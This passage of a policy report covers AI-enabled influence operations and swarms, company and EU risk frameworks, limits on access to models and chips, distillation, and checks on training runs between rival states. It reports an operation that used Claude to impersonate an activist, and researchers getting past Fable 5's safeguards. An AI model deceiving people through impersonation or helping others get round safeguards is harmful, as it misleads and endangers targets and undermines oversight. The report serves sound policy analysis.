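An operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, more closely resembled the conversations in the experiments. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that they were talking with an AI-assisted account. The targets trusted the person they thought they were talking to, an advantage that the experiments never tested. The operation profiled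 only dozens of people in detail, but being drawn into opposition politics by an impostor could be dangerous for someone in Iran. The operation falls in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

The low ratings need some caution. Anthropic often catches operations while their operators are still preparing them, and some of these campaigns had little reach because Anthropic stopped them. It also can't track content once it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public evidence. The most successful covert operations may be ones that nobody has found.

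### The case for treating it as a catastrophic risk

The people most worried about this route have AI swarms in mind, a larger threat than a thousand fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to the reactions they get, and work across platforms with little supervision. The 22 researchers include David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who also worked on the persuasion experiments.

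People judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think, so a swarm of thousands of fake accounts that appear to agree could shift opinion without offering a single good reason. The agents could join a community months in advance, learn its slang and test many small variations of a message. Platforms usually find fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, so agents that vary their wording and timing would be harder to detect this way.

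Schroeder and colleagues are especially concerned about the loss of independent judgement. The average of many people's guesses is often better than an expert's, because individual errors cancel out. They cancel much less when everyone has been listening to the same voices. If people's errors have a correlation of *r*, a crowd of *n* people is worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

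If the errors of 1,000 people have a correlation of just 0.1, their combined judgment is only about as accurate as that of ten independent people. An AI swarm could therefore waste most of a crowd's knowledge by making people's mistakes slightly more alike, without convincing everyone of the same falsehood.

Agents could also harass journalists and officials until they withdrew from public life. They could fill the web with invented material so that future AI models learn it as fact, which the operators of a pro-Russian network of websites already appear to be trying. In the worst case, years of manufactured doubt about courts and election officials would make people willing to accept a postponed election. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional on how platforms, news organisations and governments respond.

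Van Diggelen and colleagues, who are defence researchers, object that people often dismiss the effects of disinformation as minor and short-lived, although lies passed down over generations helped prepare the way for the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide. These examples show that propaganda can contribute to mass killing. But in both cases the killing also needed an organised force willing to do it, and neither shows how much a foreign network of fake accounts could add. The researchers also concede that AI has yet to revolutionise the field.

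### The case against

Sceptics can cite an example from Schroeder and colleagues' own article. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues blame this partly on the limits of human labour, which AI removes. Those limits explain the operation's expense better than its narrow audience. If the same one per cent follow the new accounts too, ten times as many posts will mostly reach people who have already seen plenty. To reach new people, a swarm would have to enter communities that the old operation never did. AI agents might manage this, but the campaigns Anthropic described mostly did not.

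The experiments also partly support the sceptics. Personalisation added little, the effects had mostly faded within months, and the AI's advantage over skilled humans disappeared when it had to write short messages. In a real contest, both sides can use AI, and their efforts may partly cancel out.

But the experiments measured one or two conversations, while the swarm argument is about daily contact over years. If a single conversation still has an effect of 1.9 points after several months, ten might have a much larger effect, or the later ones might add nothing because the person has already heard the arguments. None of these studies tested which is true. A trial that followed people through months of regular contact would do more to settle this than another comparison of models, though it would be difficult to run ethically without telling them.

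The hypothesis that AI persuasion could cause a catastrophe is reasonable but has little direct support so far. The lesser risk, that AI makes deception cheaper for governments and firms that already practise it, is well documented.

### How companies and the EU have decided

AI developers have to decide whether a model's persuasiveness could ever be a reason to hold back its release. OpenAI once treated it as one in an early version of its framework for severe risks, which tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

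OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks on 15 April 2025. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The announcement does not apply each criterion to persuasion, but the last is the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions change slowly and can change back. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological risks also lost their tracked status and became a subject for research.

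OpenAI still restricts political campaigning with its tools and investigates influence operations. A model with a "high" capability in a tracked area needs adequate safeguards before release, but persuasion no longer has a "high" threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that the wider update divided safety experts, with some praising its clearer categories.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra precautions. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to document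 why the remaining risk was acceptable.

Google labels this threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. It recommends the same level of protection against theft of the model weights as for weapons-related capabilities, but argues against anything more costly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. The 2026 version introduced a lower warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not for manipulation. Google puts manipulation on the same list as weapons, but its reasons for treating it more lightly resemble the criterion that probably kept manipulation off OpenAI's list.

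It is also unclear how to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. A 13-point shift in a paid chat is arguably a substantial change in beliefs, but it is weak evidence of severe harm. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a study with human participants that measures both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. That should help with the first half of the definition, substantial changes in beliefs. The second half, severe harm, depends on who uses the model and how many people they can reach, which tests of the model cannot measure.

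The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names manipulation as one of four risks that need particular attention, along with weapons threats, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says developers must always assess all four. If OpenAI follows the code, it therefore has to assess manipulation in Europe, even though its own framework no longer tracks that risk.

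The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence on manipulation without either breaking the code.

The law may also cover the wrong models. It presumes that a model poses this kind of risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, training the small Llama model that matched GPT-4o took about a thirteenth of that. The Llama model needed a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies, and OpenAI could refuse to supply one to a propagandist, but an open-weight model could probably do that job by now.

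## Restricting access to dangerous AI models

A rule that covers only the largest AI models will miss a small one that has become just as capable, and every attempt to control models runs into some version of this problem. People still want to try because only a few companies train the leading models, whereas thousands of chemical plants could make something dangerous. These companies need many scarce chips, and most keep their finished weights private. If governments could keep dangerous models away from the people most likely to misuse them, they might have less need to search laboratories or police what people post.

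### A plan modelled on uranium

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out the fullest plan of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors, are less predictable, so the plan aims to limit what those actors can do.

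Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, an approach they call "compute security". A company selling the chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and would make sure that chips declared obsolete had gone out of use. A chip could also estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could switch itself off if it was in a country where it wasn't allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not to end it.

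"Information security" means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Companies would vet their staff and give few of them access to the weights, and intelligence agencies would warn companies about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to protect against well-funded terrorist groups and disloyal employees, because they think keeping out the best foreign spy agencies is implausible. Trying could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also consider theft by a superpower less dangerous than publication, because terrorists can download whatever a company publishes. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

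The last element proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, "AI security", combines model safeguards with checks on customers' identities, so that real virologists could still get help. Governments would have to test these measures, because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret. The group prefers legal liability to licences because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

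Comparing chips with uranium is reasonable in one respect, because chips are also physical objects that officials can count. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips matter as much as uranium does, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its test performance. This is good evidence that more chips make a better model, but a government cannot use it to work out how many chips a particular dangerous ability will require next year.

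The proposed ban on open-weight models that match expert virologists may already be out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could beat most expert virologists on written questions. On an index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2. The index does not measure virology, and the margins of error overlap, but at least one open-weight model probably now matches o3 on the virology questions. Governments could still set a higher threshold, but they would have had about nine months between the two models' releases to agree on the original one.

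### The falling price of a fixed capability

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could soon help people commit terrible attacks. She objects that Hendrycks and colleagues treat two targets as one. A government might want to watch the most advanced models at any given time, which cost more to train every year. It might also want to keep people from getting any model with a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Building a model with that ability may be extremely expensive at first, but it soon gets cheaper.

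Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective each year. The amount of uranium needed has not shrunk in this way, but the resources needed to reach a given AI capability have.

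Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the price falls. They used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to give every model a single ability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. When methods improve, *b* rises, and developers can reach the same score with less compute. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average value of *k* was 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of:

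exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train. The table shows the cost of reaching the same level of ability later, if cost falls in proportion to the compute required. The slower and faster rates are Ho and colleagues' estimates from two individual families of models.

| Years later | Fourfold yearly fall | Sixfold yearly fall | Twentyfold yearly fall |
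|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $17 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $2.8 million | $250,000 |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | $12,500 |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that only a large company could afford becomes affordable for a small one in about three years. A higher starting price adds little delay. If the first model had cost $1 billion, the price would reach $0.5 million only about fifteen months later than in the table.

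The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year. The fall itself is much better established than its speed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years, a slower but still large drop.

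The estimate also covers only the compute for the final training run. It leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which would raise an imitator's costs, and any fall in the price of computing, which would lower them. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large models, and say they lack the data to test this. Their tests measure general ability, and the cost of training a model that can help with weapons could fall more slowly if that ability depends on rare or secret data. An imitator also does not need to train a model if someone has already published the weights of an equally good one.

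Two models in Epoch AI's data show how quickly the computation needed to reach a given score can fall. The American company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after training it with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 got about the same score with roughly 1/86 as many. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, so this is an extreme case and not a typical rate. But a government that judged danger by training compute would have rated Kimi K2.5 far less dangerous than Grok 4, despite their similar scores.

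Cheaper training also helps the leading AI developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which the biggest spenders get further ahead with the same money. Defenders with the best models might therefore stay ahead of attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but not well enough to justify trying to prevent access to older capabilities.

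By her argument, chip controls can still limit how many countries and companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. She also doubts that location-reporting chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

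Toner wants governments to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, or start preparing earlier by forecasting the capability better.

Open-weight models largely determine when a buffer ends, because their developers cannot withdraw them once released. Several groups have estimated how far these models are behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, tests hacking skills. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's own estimates for hacking and general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results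 on tests whose questions are secret.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

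The longer lag on private tests may mean that developers of open-weight models have tuned them, deliberately or not, to questions the models had already seen. If so, the public figures understate the buffer. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged in 2026 that GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model at hacking, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. None of these estimates covers biology or chemistry, and UK AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities.

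The trend is unclear too. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. It adds that this does not show whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. The buffer for that jump could therefore be longer than usual.

Even ten months is a short time for the institutions that would have to use it. After the Salisbury attack, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed more than two years to update its schedules of controlled chemicals. The US government still had not replaced its DNA screening framework sixteen months after the president ordered a new one. If a defence takes two years to build and the buffer lasts six months, work has to begin eighteen months before any model has the ability. Forecasting is therefore at least as important as delay, and somebody has to fund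 defences before the danger exists.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, another developer can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. The developer sends the strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from these worked examples what the stronger one needed a great deal of compute to learn. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because these models' abilities depend partly on compute used outside their own training runs.

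Chip controls and security around the weights do not stop someone from copying a model through distillation, because the copier only needs to be a customer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that look for distillation as well as for dangerous questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it. Distillation is hard to detect because each question may be innocent even when the overall pattern is suspicious, and a copier can spread the questions over many accounts. Such customers are also hard to keep out. Anthropic banned a hidden reseller in May 2026, but it returned within days.

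Distillation trains a copy only on the original model's answers, so if the original refuses questions about weapons, the copy's developer gets no direct answers to train on. But general skill in science and reasoning carries over, and the developer decides which safeguards to add, if any. A company that gives only a few trusted customers access to a new model delays both distillation and misuse, which is a good argument for releasing the most dangerous models in stages.

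### Restricted release in 2026

Anthropic tried a staged release that year. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company at first considered the model too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. A small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work, while the public received Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stricter safeguards.

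The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off all its customers to comply, because it had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in.

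According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Tech Policy Press reports that the government let what its letter called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

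Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the flaw. But if weaker models could do the same work, the order denied attackers almost nothing while it cut off every legitimate user for nearly three weeks. The value of any restriction on access depends on what people can get elsewhere, just as uplift does.

The episode also shows that restricted release needs systems and standards that did not exist at the time. Anthropic could separate trusted partners from other customers, but it could not sort customers by nationality at short notice. The companies and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a gap in a model's safeguards was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a gap by how much it lets people do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill it takes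 to exploit and how easily people can find out about it.

### American export rules

The June order applied export controls in two new ways. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

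An earlier rule, from January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally refuse licences except for exports to a list of friendly countries, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

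The exemption was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equally capable one for free. But it meant that the controls would loosen whenever open-weight models improved, so the rule could protect America's lead without keeping any particular ability out of reach. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations had the same weakness, since training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that amount.

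The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the limits several times. These controls can slow a rival's largest projects, but they do little to stop a small group from running a model that someone else has trained.

American policy in 2026 was strictest on the models that were already easiest to control. The government could stop Anthropic with one letter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risks apparently do not cover open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

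### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urge governments to reject non-proliferation and concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse. Someone who asks for a persuasive email might be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords, and the request may be the same in both cases. The harm comes from how an attacker combines many ordinary tasks, which the model cannot observe. They conclude that safeguards in the model will either block too much or miss determined attackers. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology when its classifiers could not distinguish work on weakening a virus from work on strengthening it.

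They would therefore put the main defences at the steps an attack has to go through. These are filters, safer browsers and staff training against fraudulent email, and controls on materials and screening of DNA orders against biological weapons. Such defences work whichever model, if any, the attacker used.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that non-proliferation can make the world more fragile. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secret, a single leak can undo it. If everyone relies on the same few models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone. Defenders may lose access to tools they need while attackers train their own. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more people to maintain the same protection, a point Toner also makes.

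A later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary government action. It argues that nuclear non-proliferation was enormously expensive and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, so restricting access delays its spread by a few months at most. But resilience is harder politically, because it needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and companies, while a president acting alone can restrict an AI company.

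Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and did not object to the power itself.

### What the resilience view leaves open

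The buffer may be too short. Toner herself does not like the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Attackers can also adapt faster than the institutions they attack. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

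Some harms also have no ready defence. Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their evidence from computer security, where automatic tools for finding flaws have been freely available for years and have helped defenders more than attackers. A software company can repair a billion machines with one update, but a vaccine against a new disease has to be tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. Success with software is therefore weak evidence that biological defences would be ready in time.

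They also write that biological terrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the information is already online. This claim was easier to defend before Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, in which people with AI did far better than people with only the internet. The larger laboratory trial found no such gap in practical work, so the claim may still hold for novices doing lab work, but it now needs evidence from current models.

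The two sides are closer on biology than their language suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Narayanan and Kapoor all support screening DNA orders, which is itself a way of restricting access. They disagree about whether governments should restrict access to the model, the materials or both. Restricting materials has a considerable advantage, because their price does not fall sixfold a year as the price of a given AI capability does.

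### Where resilience can replace denial

No city can withstand a nuclear explosion, and medical care and evacuation plans would only reduce the number of deaths, so a nuclear attack has to be prevented. The most important way to do that is to deny attackers plutonium and enriched uranium, which inspectors and guards already do. Restricting AI models is a useful extra precaution against a state that is short of specialists, but it is unlikely to decide whether a small group gets a bomb.

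Resilience can do more against chemical weapons. The harm does not spread from person to person, so detectors, protective equipment, antidotes and prepared hospitals can save many lives in an attack, though not the lives of the people closest to it. Many of the ingredients are traded commercially, and some attackers will get them whatever governments do. Restricting models might delay some of these attackers, but it would not prevent attacks with chlorine, which an attacker can use without help from AI.

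Defenders have the fewest options against influence operations, because withholding the best models would deprive a propagandist of very little. A small open-weight model can already persuade people, and AI loses most of its advantage over a skilled writer in short posts. Defences have to come from platforms that remove fake accounts, journalists who expose hidden sponsors and election officials who can recount paper ballots. Researchers have little evidence on how well these measures would work against a sustained campaign by a swarm of AI agents. The measures also offer little protection against a campaign run by the government or company that controls the main channels.

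Delay helps most on the biological route. A disease can spread far beyond the place of the attack, the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and defences that work against many diseases, such as stockpiled masks, early detection and faster vaccine production, are only partly in place. Keeping a capable model private or tightly supervised for some months could help a great deal if governments used the time to build these defences. But with a lag of four to ten months, a programme that starts only when a closed model shows the dangerous ability will probably finish too late, so governments would have to start earlier, based on forecasts of that ability.

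## Checking large AI training runs between rival states

If the United States kept a dangerous model private and a Chinese company then released an equally capable one, the restriction would gain very little time. China has the same worry about American companies. A government that wants to slow the most advanced AI projects, or at least hear about them in advance, therefore needs a way to check on its rivals. Most proposals begin with training compute, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

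*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement that makes a good test case. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a set number of operations before starting it and let the other side monitor it. A hidden run of that size would be a violation. Each country would get some warning of what the other was about to build, and neither would have to stop developing AI.

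### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose that a run takes 10²⁶ operations and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the software uses only 40 per cent of that speed. The developer then needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses about 45 megawatts. A country would find it hard to hide a site like that.

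Ho and colleagues expect training methods to become roughly six times as efficient in a year. The same capability would then take only about 5,400 chips and 7.5 megawatts. After a second year at that rate, it would take 900 chips. A violator could also halve the number of chips by training for twice as long.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, took roughly a seventeenth of that many operations to train, so its developer, Moonshot, would not have had to declare it.

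Daley still considers training compute worth monitoring for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But a treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly, and every reduction would open more data centres to inspection.

### Finding and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a data centre can be hard to recognise from outside. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could together handle the run in the example, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too.

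Countries could start an inventory of AI chips using existing technology. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. The first count would be the hardest to trust. China might not want to list chips that its companies had obtained in breach of American export controls, and either country could keep some back for a secret project. Inspectors could confirm every chip on a list without knowing about undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq.

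Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on the reports.

Satellite images and public records can help find undeclared data centres. They are much more likely to reveal a new 45-megawatt site than 900 chips in an ordinary office building.

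### Checking what the chips did

Chips can still do forbidden work after inspectors have counted them. In "compute accounting", a data centre's operator records every job its chips do. Inspectors check these records and work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

This resembles the accounting of nuclear material and has a similar weakness when the quantities are large. If a country has two million chips like those in the example and can account for 98 per cent of their time, the other 2 per cent equals 40,000 chips running constantly. That is enough for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, provided the violator can combine unaccounted time from different sites. Once training becomes six times as efficient, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of the time to rule out a model of the same ability.

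Inspectors can test the records by repeating a sample of the declared work. An operator normally saves a model's weights at intervals during training. The inspectors choose one interval, start from the weights saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare their result with the weights saved at its end. If the chips had been doing something else, the two sets of weights should not match.

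Inspectors can detect widespread false records by checking a small random sample. If a tenth of the recorded intervals are false, 29 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one. If only one in a hundred is false, inspectors need about 300 checks for the same chance.

These figures assume that a check always detects a false record. A violator could try to design code and data that pass the check, and researchers do not yet have reliable tests for this. Repeating an honest run can also give slightly different results, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors would also need to repeat the run on computers that both countries trust, because the code, data and weights are among a company's most valuable secrets.

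Limiting the connections between chips would let inspectors check a data centre while learning much less about its work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers to its users, but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run requires. One such group would need about 62 years to complete the run in the example. A permitted data centre would then be physically different from a forbidden one, much as silos distinguished missiles from space rockets. Scher and Thiergart think this design would require only minor changes to existing technology.

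### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines the possible methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The plan covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, but not smaller projects.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
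|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep protected records of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but they are not secure enough against a hostile state |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have examined intercept the data passing between chips | Researchers still have to develop suitable devices and ways to analyse the data |
| **Sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate total chip use, and inspectors repeat samples of the work | Needs trusted computers and better tests for false records |
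| **Whistleblowers** | Employees report violations through protected channels | Could start with little preparation |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start with little preparation |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The first three layers are the most exact but also the least ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect violators could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Some of this research could be fairly quick. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In the meantime, countries could make up for missing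 technology by giving inspectors more access, but this would expose more secrets.

### The people who would know

A whistleblower needs a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying an American programme that rewards people who report financial crime. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports a secret government project may need asylum more than money, so Scher would extend asylum to the person's family.

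Suppose that 200 people know about a secret run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent.

The lower figure may be more accurate for a closed state. Biopreparat had existed for about fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, and a secret AI project could also hide its purpose from most of its staff. But the project's leaders could never be sure that nobody would talk, so even an unreliable programme is a useful deterrent.

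Inspectors could also interview staff, a right the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors at the sites they visit. Scher suggests asking companies for regular statements that no forbidden work is going on. Several employees from different departments would sign each statement, so one dishonest manager could not produce it alone. Lie detectors are a much weaker option, because scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

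### Research that needs only a few chips

Better training methods come partly from experiments too small for anyone to notice. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing capacity of fewer than eight high-end chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight chips from the earlier example could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

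Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so developers have to repeat promising experiments with more chips, which makes the experiments easier to detect. Limits on large runs would therefore slow research as well as training, but they would not stop research.

Some people want to go further and restrict the research itself. Scher lists 28 measures that might help to enforce such a restriction, including AI programs that review a company's code, monitoring software on researchers' computers and inspectors who work full-time inside AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has similarly stationed inspectors at power stations since 1978. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to monitor, though doing so would greatly reduce their privacy.

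That number is also likely to matter less as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But while a government can keep track of a well-known scientist, AI systems would be much harder to find because they can run in many places at once.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Hatz found that several proposals for governing AI copy the controls on nuclear material. The comparison holds for the supply of advanced chips, which are scarce physical objects that a handful of companies make in large, specialised factories. A country that wants thousands of them has to make or buy them, and doing either leaves evidence.

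Once in use, the chips are more like enrichment plants than uranium. They produce model weights, which are much harder to control than nuclear material because copying them costs almost nothing and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors who missed the training run could not find out who had the weights by counting the country's chips.

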